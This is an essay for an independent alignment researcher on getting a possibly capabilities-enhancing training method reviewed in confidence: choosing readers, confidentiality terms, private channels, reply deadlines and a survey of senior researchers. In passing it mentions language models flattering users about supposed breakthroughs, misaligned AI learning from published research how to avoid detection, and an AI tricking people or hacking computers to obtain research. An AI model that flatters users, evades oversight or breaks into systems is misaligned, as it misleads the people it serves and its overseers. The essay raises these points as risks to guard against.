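Someone who works at one of the companies that build the most advanced models may be the best judge of whether the training procedure is new, because these companies keep much of their research secret and outsiders easily overestimate how original their ideas are. But an employee may not be free to tell our researcher that the company already uses her procedure. Even if it does, posting the procedure could still help the company's competitors.

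She would also be showing the procedure to someone at a company that could use it. Even a reader who means to keep it secret can't forget it, and may find it hard to ignore when a colleague runs into the problem it solves. Conjecture told its staff to be especially careful around capabilities engineers, executives, public figures and influencers, as well as people who had shared such information before or didn't take the danger seriously. By that standard, an alignment researcher at a laboratory is a safer reader than an engineer who trains its models, though the researcher may later change jobs and will still know the procedure.

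For the training procedure, at least two of the three readers should probably be from outside the labs. If she wants an insider's opinion, she could ask only whether a saving of that size would be news, without describing how to get it.

Readers who share an outlook tend to make the same mistakes, as in the table's last column. Bostrom and colleagues made the same point about voting, which corrects for people's biases only if those biases are at least partly independent. Alignment researchers' outlooks differ a great deal. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* observed that one researcher's picture of the danger may look ridiculous to another, and that nobody knows whose is closest to the truth. Three friends from the same research group may all miss a danger that would be obvious to someone with a different idea of how AI will advance.

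So our researcher might choose one reader who expects progress to come mostly from larger training runs and another who expects it to come from better methods. The first may care more about anything that makes training cheaper, and the second may be quicker to see what else the method could lead to. It also helps if they answer separately before they talk to each other. She shouldn't pick somebody who thinks nobody should publish any ideas about AI, or that everyone should publish everything, because their answer would be the same whatever the draft said.

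If she has a co-author, they need at least one reader they both trust. Conjecture had a similar rule for projects it shared with other organisations, under which one or more people acceptable to both sides would settle disagreements.

### Writers with no contacts

Most of this advice assumes that an author has several suitable people to choose from, but even writers who know the field often don't. *publishing alignment research and exfohazards* names Yudkowsky as someone who could be trusted with any draft but couldn't be sent a private message about every one. In practice, the writer sent drafts to the few people who were both trustworthy and socially acceptable to message.

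The same writer wanted LessWrong to let people choose who could read each of their posts, perhaps with a standard list of trusted people, and suggested that permission to post on the Alignment Forum might be a good enough sign of trustworthiness. One commenter on *publishing alignment research and exfohazards* was uneasy about an official list for the whole community, because it would certainly give status to the people on it and leaving somebody off would look like an accusation. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* found only informal networks for sharing work privately, which would be hard to expand safely.

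A newcomer can get into such a network through a training programme or a mentor. In 2022, Conjecture ran an incubator called Refine for five independent researchers. It didn't produce the radically new research agendas Conjecture had hoped for, but most participants thought the main benefit was becoming more immersed in the field. Conjecture didn't plan to run Refine again, though it also sponsored the MATS and ARENA programmes. Someone who has been through a programme like these should at least know a person to ask, even if that person can only suggest a better reader. Another suggestion, from the 2024 debate about secrecy, was for researchers to form small groups that stay together long enough to build trust, and to discuss their work there before releasing it more widely.

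Grantmakers are another possibility. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked *how to disclose a new x risk*, meaning a newly discovered threat to humanity's survival, several people recommended the staff of Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. A member of its biosecurity team offered to help and linked to a contact form. The questioner doubted that a prominent expert would reply to a stranger, but others thought one probably would, or would at least know someone more junior who could handle it. One specialist expected that experts would much rather have someone "pester" them with a mistaken worry than see a real danger spread because its discoverer was too nervous to write. Both the specialist and the grantmaker asked people to leave sensitive details out of the first message.

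These offers came mostly from people who worked on pandemics, a smaller field with more experience of dangerous information. Alignment researchers might not be as welcoming, but a short message without the details takes little effort to send.

An author who can't reach any reviewers can still correct for the unilateralist's curse on her own. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that she imagine herself as the most optimistic of all the people who have had the idea, and ask whether she would still want to act. They also calculated how cautious she should be when the values of possible actions and the errors in people's estimates both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If two people could act, each should do so only if her estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. Few authors can put numbers like these on a draft, so it may be more useful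 to apply a cruder method, guessing how a majority of the others would vote and following that.

### An AI model as the first reader

An AI model is an attractive first reader, especially for somebody with no contacts, because it replies at once and doesn't spread the idea. It can search for earlier work on the procedure and check the measurements for mistakes. If the savings turn out to come from a bug, she no longer needs anyone else to read the draft.

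Models are less reliable at judging how important an author's idea is. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* warned in 2025 that more and more people wrongly believed they had made a scientific breakthrough with a language model's help, and that they far outnumbered the people who really had. Others on the forum blamed the models' tendency to flatter users and give every project the benefit of the doubt. One person half-decided that the warning didn't apply because the AI had only helped to organise the reasoning. This person wrote to experts, heard nothing back, and guessed that they were swamped with similar-looking nonsense. If so, cold messages now have more competition than they used to.

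AI systems have done a lot of real research since then, so more of these breakthroughs are presumably genuine. But flattery can still mislead an author. If she hopes her idea matters, a model may agree that it is dangerously powerful, and if she is eager to post, it may tell her there is no risk. She can reduce the problem by starting a new conversation, presenting the draft as somebody else's and asking for the best case for and against posting it. Nobody seems to have measured how well models distinguish dangerous drafts from harmless ones, so the table can't include an error rate for them. Asking the same model seven times wouldn't help much, because its answers would share most of their mistakes.

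Confidentiality is a bigger problem for this draft. If she uses a model on a company's servers, she sends her training procedure to a company that may well train models itself. The company might store the text, let staff read it or use it in training, depending on its terms and her settings. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one user worried that asking search engines and chatbots questions might teach those systems about hazardous ideas, and the person who replied did not know how to prevent it.

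A model that runs on her own computer avoids this, and she can use it for a test that would be harder for any human reader to do. She describes the problem her procedure solves, but not the procedure itself, and prompts the model for ideas many times. If her procedure appears in the output, other people can probably get the same result, so there is less to gain from keeping it secret. If it never appears, she has learned less, because a stronger model that can run its own experiments might still find it.

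## Sending the idea without spreading it

Once the independent researcher has chosen her readers, she can ask each of them whether they would read something in confidence, agree terms with those who would, and only then send the idea. Anyone who drops out before she sends it has learned very little.

### The first message

Many people announce that something is confidential and then say it without waiting for the listener to agree, a habit Raemon complained about in *Can you keep this confidential?*, a 2020 LessWrong post. Others do ask, but in a tone that makes it awkward to refuse.

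Asking for confidentiality after sending the idea is worse, because if one of our researcher's readers refused, they would already know her procedure. Mikhail Samin once told Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, something sensitive about a third party, and later asked him not to use it against that party. Habryka wouldn't promise. Samin (2025) made the disagreement public in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, as an argument against funding the organisation. Habryka said that Samin had misdescribed his views, but he did think that keeping secrets is a burden and that people who ask for secrecy should expect to be refused.

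Her first message might look like this:

> Hello. I'm an independent interpretability researcher, and I've read your posts on probing. I have an unpublished training method that makes small models easier to inspect, but I'm worried that it might also be useful for capabilities. I've tested it in six runs, and the effect was about the same each time. Would you be willing to read two pages in confidence and tell me whether you think I should post it? It would probably take an afternoon. I'd ask you not to share the idea or use it in your own work for three months, though we can discuss that first. If you're working on something similar, or might have to report it to your employer, please tell me before I send anything. It's fine to say no without giving a reason.

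The message leaves out how much cheaper training becomes and which part of the procedure she changed. Stating the size of the saving would make a busy reader more likely to reply, but it would also tell them that a large saving is possible, which might be enough to start them looking for it. She has to mention training so that the reader can tell whether they know enough to judge the idea and whether they have a conflict of interest.

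Writing also gives the reader time to think. When Raemon has these preliminary conversations in person, both people avoid looking at each other, because a facial expression can reveal something before they have agreed on anything.

### The terms

A reader who says yes may still have a different idea of what they agreed to. Some people treat a secret as an oath to take to the grave, while others mean only that they will keep quiet until a controversy has passed. Raemon's own default offer is a modest effort to keep the secret's reproduction number below one, and anything stricter is a favour that the other person has to ask for. (The term comes from epidemiology. Here it means the average number of new people told by each person who knows.)

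That standard is too weak for a training trick, though it may be good enough for gossip. If each person tells r others on average, and r is below one, a secret given to one reader reaches an average of 1/(1 − r) people, including the reader. That is two people if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9, so three readers could all meet the standard and still spread the procedure to 30 people. She should ask them to tell nobody, and to check with her if they want an exception.

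A request to tell nobody is clearer if it spells out who that includes. One commenter on Raemon's post would tell a partner anything unless asked not to, and another had a three-year-old who could read and asked about words on the screen. Conjecture told its staff not to make exceptions for partners, because an exception would require everyone on a project to trust everyone else's partner. A reader in 2026 may also have an AI assistant that reads their email, so the terms should cover AI assistants too.

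The next term is how long the promise lasts. Ben Pace, who took part in the discussion after Raemon gave the post as a talk, was much more likely to agree to keep a secret for three months than for four years or permanently. A short limit makes it easier to find readers, but they are free to talk once it expires, even if all of them thought the procedure was dangerous. Our researcher could ask for three months and arrange to discuss an extension before the promise expires. The promise should end early if somebody publishes the procedure.

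Authors may forget to say what a reader can do with the idea. A reader could keep the procedure secret and still use it to train a model. An author who is happy for the reader to use it in safety research should say so. The two can also agree on what the reader may tell other people. Conjecture keeps a written list of such details for each secret project, but for a single draft it would be enough to let the reader say that they had reviewed something about training.

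### How much to send

After they agree, she can still send the idea in stages, starting with a short summary of what the procedure does, how much it saves, how large the test models were and how hard it would be for others to adopt. A reader might see from the summary alone that her comparison was unfair and the saving isn't real.

Otherwise, she explains how the procedure works. Most readers will probably need this, because a description of an idea's benefits doesn't show whether it is new or what else it might lead to. They are less likely to need her code and exact settings, which would make the procedure much easier to copy. If they doubt the measurements, she can run the checks they suggest and report the results. But she should include anything that might make the idea more dangerous, or they may approve a harmless version of it.

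### Choosing a channel

A private message on LessWrong is suitable for the first step, which contains nothing secret, but less suitable for the idea itself. According to LessWrong's FAQ, moderators generally have access to the site's data, though they say they don't casually read private messages. They can also view drafts, but almost never do unless the author wants help with a technical problem. They have, however, sometimes skimmed a new user's drafts when considering a ban. The site also stores earlier versions of a draft, so a paragraph the author deletes may still exist.

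An author can share a LessWrong draft with named users or with anyone who has the link. As LessWrong points out in its editor guide, a recipient can pass the link on, but the author can turn off link access at any time. If she does this without having named any users, comments made in the draft disappear, so she should save them first. She can share a draft only if she has at least one point of karma (the site's measure of how well other users have received her contributions) or a moderator has reviewed her account.

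Google Docs is familiar and good for collecting comments, but it keeps a document's editing history. Someone with permission to edit can open an earlier version and find whatever the author took out. Conjecture therefore told its staff to share view-only versions, and to give access to specific people rather than anyone with the link. The author can also paste the final text into a new document, which won't contain the old history. Google, which trains AI models, can still access the text.

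With end-to-end encrypted services such as Signal, only the participants' devices can decrypt messages, so the service's operator can't read them. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* proposes a central hub for sensitive work. It leans towards trusting only encrypted services with especially alarming ideas, but expects such ideas to be rare. Encryption doesn't prevent a reader from copying the text or showing somebody their screen.

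Conjecture preferred speech for its secret and private projects. Writing is more useful for sharing information, but it leaves more traces, often automatically and unnoticed. Calls can leave traces too if software records or transcribes them. Speech also makes an idea harder to review, because a reader can't check a table of measurements from memory, and readers who hear slightly different explanations may judge different ideas.

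She could explain the training procedure's mechanism in an unrecorded call and send the measurements in a document through an encrypted service, so that neither the call nor the document would contain both.

### A forum with encrypted posts

A 2024 proposal, preserved in *All of Morphism's Comments + Replies*, would have allowed private sharing on a copy of the Alignment Forum using public-key encryption. In this system, each person has two linked keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it.

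Everyone who wanted to share or receive sensitive ideas would publish a 4096-bit public key. An author would choose the readers of each post, and her own computer would encrypt it with their keys before uploading it. The server would only ever hold encrypted text. Readers would download the post and decrypt it on their own machines. (A key of this type can directly encrypt only about 500 bytes, so in practice the software would encrypt the post with a random key and then encrypt that key separately for each reader.)

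A commenter, mako yass, thought this was too much for a first version because people are bad at looking after keys. Everyone mako yass knew who had used encrypted chat on Element had lost their keys. Thieves can also steal keys, and the proposal had no way to replace one or recover an account. Morphism replied that Signal had worked well in practice. This didn't prove much to mako yass, because Signal didn't try to transfer old encrypted messages to a new session, and so people wouldn't notice that they had lost access to them.

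Nobody appears to have built the forum. It would have kept administrators and anyone who hacked the server from reading the posts, but an author would still have had to find readers she trusted. For three readers, an existing encrypted messenger provides most of the same protection.

### Public text and AI training data

If an author who can't find private reviewers posts a vague description of her idea and asks who can help, other people may see the post and AI companies may collect it as training data. *Is Open Alignment Research Creating an Infohazard?* raised the worry that published alignment research could teach misaligned AI systems how to avoid detection. If the idea is a training procedure, the more immediate problem is that a future model might suggest it to anyone who asks how to cut costs.

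*Consider keeping your threat models private* discussed moving all conversations about new kinds of AI threat off the public internet and telling only the people best placed to act. The drawback is that researchers outside the major organisations would know less about the risks those organisations take most seriously. Forums are also fairly good at combining what different people know.

These drawbacks are much smaller for a single draft that the author may publish in a few weeks anyway. In the discussion of *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, people thought that keeping worrying material out of training data was worthwhile and took little effort. This is also easier before publication, because people may copy or discuss a public post in places that a later clean-up would miss. But the original post's author didn't want to give up much convenience for this, because the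 extra precautions would have to work against an AI system that could already misuse the research and could already trick people or break into computers to get it, yet somehow wasn't extremely dangerous without it.

### What binds a reader

Conjecture acknowledged in 2022 that trust between organisations rested mostly on reputation. Anyone who leaked an agreed secret would permanently damage their reputation, and the field was small enough for this to matter. This risk is less of a deterrent when several people know the secret, since nobody may be able to show who leaked it. It also does little to deter a reader who doesn't care what alignment researchers think of them.

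Keeping a promise of confidentiality takes ability as well as honesty. Raemon admitted leaking at least one important piece of private information, and had almost never heard anyone else say how many secrets they had kept and how many they had let slip. *Can you keep this confidential?* recommends asking people how they know they can keep a secret. John Wentworth pointed out that this is hard to answer, because listing the secrets you have kept reveals that they exist. The commenter with the three-year-old took a better approach and described the ways a secret might get out. For example, this person refused to lie but was good at deflecting questions with the truth.

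Even careful readers can leak an idea by accident. Conjecture distinguished accidental leaks from deliberate ones and encouraged staff to report accidents quickly. Anyone who let something slip in conversation was to consult the project's leader before going back to the people who had heard it, because the best response would depend on the situation. For example, a warning might alert listeners to something important they had missed. Our researcher should likewise ask her readers to tell her about a slip before they try to fix it.

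A nondisclosure agreement turns the promise into a contract. Conjecture asked its employees and interns to sign one and made dismissal the penalty for an intentional breach. An independent researcher can't dismiss her readers, but she could sue one who broke the agreement. A lawsuit would be expensive, though, and would draw attention to the procedure without making it secret again.

A contract may also put off the people she most wants to ask. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* warned that companies doing capabilities research might regard employees who had seen confidential outside work as legally "tainted", which could discourage them from taking part. Roman Leventov's *Has private AGI research made independent safety research ineffective already?* (2023) suggested stricter terms for a private research programme run by one or more safety laboratories, with nondisclosure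 and noncompete agreements and limits on publishing. Those terms might suit people who work together for years, but a short written promise with an end date is more realistic for one afternoon's reading.

### When the reader thinks the idea is harmless

A reader who can keep a secret may still repeat one they don't take seriously. In December 2023, Thane Ruthenis argued in *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* that a researcher who hears a supposedly dangerous idea should not pass it on or write a post refuting it, even if they find it obviously wrong or so trivial that everybody must know it already.

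Researchers disagree widely about AI risk, so people who feel free to leak whatever they think is harmless will also leak dangerous ideas. To prevent this, researchers would have to talk only to people who already agree with them.

Ruthenis made an exception for independent discovery. People who are told that an idea is an exfohazard may still discuss it if they already knew it or later find it through their own research. Telling someone an idea therefore shouldn't make them more likely to spread it. Ruthenis called this only "mostly safe", because the listener might use the idea in their own work, or half-consciously follow research that leads back to it and then believe they had discovered it independently.

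A commenter objected that the rule would let any worried person silence everybody else. If Alice tells the commenter about her research and Bob considers it dangerous, the commenter asked, why should Bob decide whether the commenter can discuss it, especially when some people think almost everything is an exfohazard? Someone replied that only the person who shared the idea gets to decide, so Bob's opinion doesn't matter. Ruthenis confirmed this and admitted that the original summary was ambiguous. The first commenter then conceded and offered a clearer wording: if someone who thinks an idea is dangerous tells you about it, you must not tell anyone else before the time you would have learned it without them.

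The new wording also allows for another commenter's suggestion that someone who would have found the idea a week later should have to keep quiet for only a week. But a fixed date is easier to follow, because people are poor judges of what they would have discovered, and a reader who considers the idea trivial will guess that it would have taken them no time at all.

The restated rule resolves the objection about Bob but doesn't require the listener's consent. Somebody could send an unwanted idea to fifty researchers and oblige all of them to keep it secret. The first message prevents this by letting the reader refuse before they learn anything.

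### When the reader already has the idea

The exception for independent discovery matters most if one of the readers is working on the same procedure. Ideally, that reader says so after the first message. The reader and the sender could then describe their work to each other a little at a time, stopping once it is clear that the two ideas differ. Conjecture gave its staff similar advice for events where they met someone whose idea resembled a secret project. Staff could listen and find out how far the person had got, but couldn't discuss the project without going through the usual approval process, even if they might not get another chance to talk.

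The case is harder if the reader finds out only after opening the draft that they already had the same idea. They were free to publish it before, and it would be unreasonable for her message to take that freedom away. But if they hadn't tested the idea and she has shown them that it works, they have learned something valuable from her. A fair arrangement lets them use and discuss what they had already worked out, but requires them to keep her measurements and any improvements secret until the agreed date. Dated notes from before they opened the draft would help show which parts were theirs.

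A reviewer who has already found the same idea is no longer an independent reader, since they may want to publish first or protect their own project. The person seeking review should ask someone else for the third opinion and, because of the unilateralist's curse, try to agree with the other discoverer on what to do.

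## How long reviews took and what to do when nobody answers

Our independent researcher has sent her first messages and is waiting. She can't look up how long this normally takes, because nobody seems to have published data on it, or even a timed account of a single review. People who showed an idea to someone rarely say how long it took. One LessWrong user had an idea for getting existing AI systems to interact with the world in a more human way and asked the forum what to do with it. The user later reported telling a friend who was closer to AI research and then dropping the idea, but didn't say how long the friend took to answer.

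That leaves one person's impression, some proposed time limits and, as a comparison, the publication rules of a large company.

### The warning from Lightcone

The impression that outside review is slow comes from a comment on Conjecture's policy by someone at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong. The policy set no deadline for the trusted outsiders who had to approve a public release. The commenter thought consulting them was the sort of thing people expect to take days but that actually takes months. Lightcone often assumed every external party would be too slow and tried not to depend on any of them. The comment describes no particular review, and a company's planning assumption is probably somewhat pessimistic.

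The commenter also proposed some limits:

| Request | Proposed limit | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share a private project with one person | Same day, ideally within 3 hours | Conjecture's infohazard coordinator |
| Add a collaborator to a secret project | 2 days | The coordinator |
| Give an opinion on changing a project's secrecy level | 5 working days | The coordinator |
| Refuse the change or start carrying it out | 2 weeks | The coordinator |
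| Vote on making a project public | About 1 month | Outsiders |

The last limit applies to outsiders, and the others apply to an employee whose job includes answering. The commenter worried that a team would otherwise finish a project two months late because the coordinator was always too busy to say who could see it. Our researcher can't hold volunteers to anything like the three-hour target, but she can likewise have outsiders agree to a time limit before they receive anything.

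Conjecture was less concerned about speed, and told its staff that the slowness of its approval process was "a feature and not a bug". A delay gives people time to reconsider, but Conjecture also said that long-running secret projects make leaks more likely, since a secret is easier to keep for one month than for ten years. It warned that people who feel stressed or isolated are more likely to talk, and someone who works alone and has waited months for a reply may well feel both. One possible remedy it suggested was a trusted support person who knows a project only in outline. Someone waiting for a review could similarly tell a friend about the wait without explaining what is in the draft.

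### Why porby's hub found no volunteers

The best evidence about how many readers were available comes from an attempt to organise them. In September 2022 the LessWrong user porby, who had just received a grant to work on alignment, published *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*. One of its invented examples closely resembles our researcher's situation. In it, an independent researcher finds a trick that makes training converge extremely fast, and uses it on a workstation to build a small model that predicts text better than one of OpenAI's. The researcher has no close contacts in the field and can think of nothing better to do than send Yudkowsky an email that is mostly screaming.

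The proposed hub would have let anyone, with or without an employer, submit a question, a paper or code. Reading submissions would require explicit approval, and only a handful of people would see the most sensitive material. Since most users couldn't see one another's submissions, somebody with wider access would have to keep track of what came in and offer guidance. porby hoped this would be manageable in such a small field.

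porby then asked about a dozen people what they thought. They generally said that the hub might be useful if it took off, but it didn't solve a problem that any of them had. None was enthusiastic about doing the coordination. The alternative was to pay highly trusted, well-informed people to coordinate when they could have been doing research, which porby thought was a questionable use of them. The hub also needed enough users to be worth joining, and porby expected people at large organisations to submit only what they would have published anyway. porby still thought there was a gap to fill, but no longer thought that this design would fill it.

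Roman Leventov replied that this was a problem for the whole field, so it didn't matter much whether the hub would help each person porby had asked. He suggested a simpler design, in which a safety laboratory would run a single shared space like its own internal documents and chat. All members would see the same material, so nobody would have to pass information between people with different permissions. He couldn't imagine it going unused, because three people had been frustrated enough to write posts about the problem and another researcher had complained to him privately.

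Those four people show there was demand for a place to share ideas, but the hub had failed mainly because it lacked people to run it. Leventov's version would take much less work to run. It would be a bad place to share the training procedure, though, because every member would learn it. He had in mind discussions that were only "mildly" hazardous.

People who declined to coordinate a hub in porby's poll might still read a draft, since coordinating is a continuing commitment and reading two pages takes an afternoon. The sample was also tiny. Even if one person in five were willing to coordinate, there would be about a 7% chance that a dozen people chosen at random would all decline.

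porby was in fact fairly optimistic about small requests. When another newcomer asked for directions, porby answered that someone polite, who wasn't pushy and didn't ask too much, would probably find many people willing to reply to private messages. It was better to let them decide that they had no time than to assume it for them. porby offered to answer occasional questions and wondered about setting up a simple registry of others who would do the same.

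It is harder to find someone to answer questions about dangerous ideas, because that person needs both knowledge and discretion, and porby thought that few people with both were available for "frequent pokes". The newcomer already kept a running research log in a Slack channel, where a mentor could look in at any time and comment as much or as little as they liked. This would take very little effort from a mentor, but the newcomer didn't know whom to trust with the potentially harmful ideas the channel would contain.

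There are probably enough readers for an occasional request, but none of them has a duty to answer. People in biosecurity have noticed the same weakness. In a discussion of *How to navigate potential infohazards*, someone recommended talking to an experienced person but admitted that this "doesn't scale very well", though the field was perhaps still too small for that to matter. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* proposed a hotline to a trusted person whom newcomers could text at any time, which would at least make it somebody's job to reply.

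### More to read in 2025 and 2026

Since then, AI has made it much easier to write something long and plausible. LessWrong adopted a policy on AI writing because more and more posts and comments seemed to be written by language models. The policy bans first-time writers from submitting any AI-generated text. In an argument about these rules, someone from the site said that about a dozen posts a day were obviously AI-written and that the team spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them, which works out to roughly 25 to 75 seconds per post.

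The Effective Altruism Forum has had similar trouble. In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed*, a daily reader complains of finding as many as 15 to 20 posts in a day, most with long, vague titles, and of feeling worn out just from reading the list. The forum's moderators had asked authors to disclose AI use, but some disclosed it needlessly and others claimed to have substantially edited text they had barely touched. In July 2026, the EA Forum (2026) announced a trial of automatic labels based on an AI detector's score.

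These figures cover public posts. Nobody seems to have counted the unsolicited messages that senior alignment researchers receive, but those have probably increased too. Our researcher should therefore write her message herself and get to the point quickly. LessWrong's *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* advises new users to make clear in about three sentences who the text is for, its main point and, if possible, the strongest evidence. This advice works equally well for private messages.

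Submitting the draft as an ordinary post and letting the moderators decide would be a bad way for her to get a private review. Moderators mostly check whether a post is good enough for the site, and they don't have long to do it. A rejection wouldn't keep the procedure secret either. As LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains, the site displays rejected posts publicly so that users can catch the moderators' mistakes.

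### Delays at AI companies

Large AI companies also hold research back, and they have staff to review it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing its Transformer papers now. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

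We can't infer how long reviewing takes from DeepMind's six-month delay, because the company chose to wait. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says the purpose is to keep a competitive advantage. DeepMind can use its own findings during the delay, but when an independent researcher holds back a draft, hardly anyone gets to use it.

Commercial secrecy also affects people outside the companies. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what their outside evaluators could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets. A reader who works for such a company, or evaluates its models, may need permission before commenting on a stranger's training method, in which case our researcher would be waiting for the employer as well as the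 reader.

### Setting a deadline

The invented numbers from the earlier calculation give a rough idea of how long she should wait. Each week of delay lost other researchers 1.5 days of work, and the review saved 17.5 days after subtracting the readers' time and the risk of leaks. A wait of about 12 weeks would cancel that benefit. At any point, waiting another week makes sense if the chance of getting the answer in that week is above about 9%. The chance is well above that for a reader who has promised to reply by Friday, but probably below it for a stranger who has ignored two messages for a month.

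She can save time at the start by writing to more people than she needs, since the first message leaves out the procedure. If each person has a one-in-three chance of agreeing, writing to two people gets her two readers only 11% of the time. The chance of getting at least two is 65% with six messages and 80% with eight. But writing to eight people takes up more people's time and lets more people know that somebody has an interesting training result, so it may be better to send four messages and then another four a week later.

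When someone agrees to read the draft, she should ask them to choose a deadline. Two weeks seems reasonable for two pages, and the month proposed for Conjecture's outsiders is a sensible maximum. She should also line up a second reader, who would see the draft only if the first dropped out.

If the date passes, she can send one reminder with a smaller question:

> Hello again. I know you're busy, so please don't worry about the full review. Could you read just the half-page summary and tell me whether you'd want someone to check this before I post it? A yes or no is enough. If you don't have time for that either, I'll ask someone else on Friday, and please delete the draft and keep the idea to yourself until the date we agreed.

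If the answer to this question is yes, she still doesn't know whether she should post, but she knows that finding another reader is worth the effort. A no from someone who has read only a summary is weaker evidence, since the danger may be in the details.

After Friday she goes to the second person. In an answer to *If I encounter a capabilities paper that kinda spooks me*, mako yass suggested a similar sequence of emailing Anthropic, whose staff should at least indicate that they had understood, and going on to the next friendliest practical alignment researchers if they didn't. That question was about somebody else's paper. When the idea is unpublished, a reader who has opened the draft but hasn't replied still adds to the risk of a leak. She also has to keep track of the date, because the first reader's three-month promise may run out while the second is still reading.

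### Posting or withholding by default

She also needs to decide in advance what she will do if nobody answers. The case for posting is that silence usually reflects the readers' workload more than her idea. If she waits indefinitely, anyone who is too busy to open an email can block her post without meaning to. A reader who found the draft alarming would probably tell her quickly, so silence may be evidence that the idea is harmless, but it is very weak evidence because most people who don't reply probably haven't read the draft.

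Computer security researchers who find a flaw commonly give the software's maker 90 days before they publish. In an Alignment Forum discussion of a hypothetical biological danger, one participant took 90 days as a starting point if a health agency refused to engage. If the agency engaged in good faith, the participant would wait as long as it asked, unless it seemed to be stalling for its own advantage.

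The rule suits security because the maker can use the time to fix the flaw, and the deadline pushes it to do so. Nobody can use those 90 days to protect the world against cheaper training. The deadline would also pressure a volunteer who owes her nothing, and threatening to publish unless they reply is likely to discourage them.

Some people prefer to withhold such ideas. Another answer about the worrying paper recommended leaning strongly towards doing nothing wherever the unilateralist's curse might apply. One alignment researcher left such ideas alone until somebody else published them, especially if there was other important work to do. If the idea turns out to be wrong, withholding it loses nothing. Withholding a draft is also reversible, unlike posting it.

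By the earlier numbers, if her readers approve, posting is worthwhile when a harmless version of the draft would be worth more than 25 days of research. If nobody answers, she faces the full 10% chance of losing 400 days, so the harmless version would have to be worth more than about 44 days. If its value is between those two figures, she should post only if her readers approve. For the description of one more circuit, which had a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, a value of even half a day would justify posting.

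Authors tend to overrate their own drafts, so she shouldn't put much trust in an estimate just above 44. If the draft describes a training procedure with a measured saving, withholding it is the better default, as long as the withholding has an end date. She can post an ordinary interpretability result that she was only slightly unsure about once the deadline passes.

She can send the draft with this message: "If I haven't heard from you by the 20th, I'll ask someone else. If nobody can review it, I'll keep it private for three months and then reconsider." The reader then knows that silence won't lead straight to publication and that a short reply would still be useful. After three months, she should check whether anyone has published the procedure and ask new readers to review the draft before she decides.

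## What readers recommended

Most published answers favour going ahead, but hardly any concern a technical idea like our researcher's. The best-documented private consultation was about a plan to fund research.

### Ajeya Cotra's survey

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, wanted to fund better measurements of what systems built from large language models could do in the real world. She expected this to speed up AI development, because the results might attract investment or help developers compare designs and training methods, but she thought the benefits were larger. To guard against the unilateralist's curse, she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI.

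Her email linked to a one-page summary of the risks and benefits and an optional four-page description of the projects she expected to fund. She asked for answers by the end of Friday, 8 September. She also told them she thought the work would probably bring superhuman AI sooner, but that it would help convince people such AI was close, if that was true, and would allow precautions that depend on what models can do.

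Cotra tried to include every major school of thought and sector, such as academics, laboratory staff, policy people and MIRI. She invited respondents to name people or groups she had missed, and nobody did. Thirty people replied, a response rate of 64%. Seventeen agreed to be named as participants. They included Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, two of the four people Conjecture had wanted as outside reviewers, and Nick Bostrom, who helped name the unilateralist's curse.

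Respondents first gave their instinct about the plan, before they thought hard or deferred to anyone. Sixteen liked it, 11 were torn, and the other three either disliked it or had no instinct. They then rated how independent their views on the subject were, from 1 to 5, and 25 chose 4 or 5. The main question was whether the programme would do more good than harm, leaving aside what else Cotra could do with her time.

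| Considered view | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Of the 30, 25 (83%) were favourable. Cotra added the four who had no idea and reported that 97% would not vote to stop the programme. That answers her question of whether a majority would want to stop it, but those four had not expressed approval. At least nine people who hadn't liked the plan at first came to favour it.

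Respondents could answer "Positive" without being very confident. The answer meant that they were as confident as they ever get about disputed questions of AI strategy, so someone who never goes much above 55% on such questions should have chosen it at 55%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave this answer but said he wasn't confident the programme would do net good. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do.

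Nate Soares was torn at first and ended with no idea whether Cotra's money would cause tests of AI models to be done well or badly. He agreed that people need to see what models can do, but saw a good chance that the tests would create a false sense of security. He thought they might miss the real problems, and that even if they found them, nobody had a workable plan for what to do next. He would much rather have seen the effort go into hard limits on the current kind of AI and into developing other kinds.

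Oliver Habryka was torn too but leaned positive, though his view depended on how the money would be spent. A $5 million run to train leading language models on a large variety of game environments seemed bad to him, while smaller fine-tuning runs for less than $1 million seemed probably good. He was less sure about ordinary interpretability research than about Cotra's programme, but guessed that such research was also worth doing.

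Christiano didn't release his answer, but in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, published that year, he defended sharing such measurements. He did so partly because he feared a sudden jump in AI's abilities if companies neglected agents at first and invested in them later.

The programme opened on 10 November, nine weeks after the survey's deadline. By then it had been split into two calls for proposals, which *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announced together. The first was for benchmarks that measure how close AI agents are to doing important real-world tasks. The second was for other kinds of evidence, such as controlled trials of whether language models make workers more productive, public polls and expert forecasts. Cotra didn't attribute the split, or any other change, to the survey.

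### How far the survey applies to a draft

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the programme, 25 of the 47 (53%) would still have been in favour, with 38% against.

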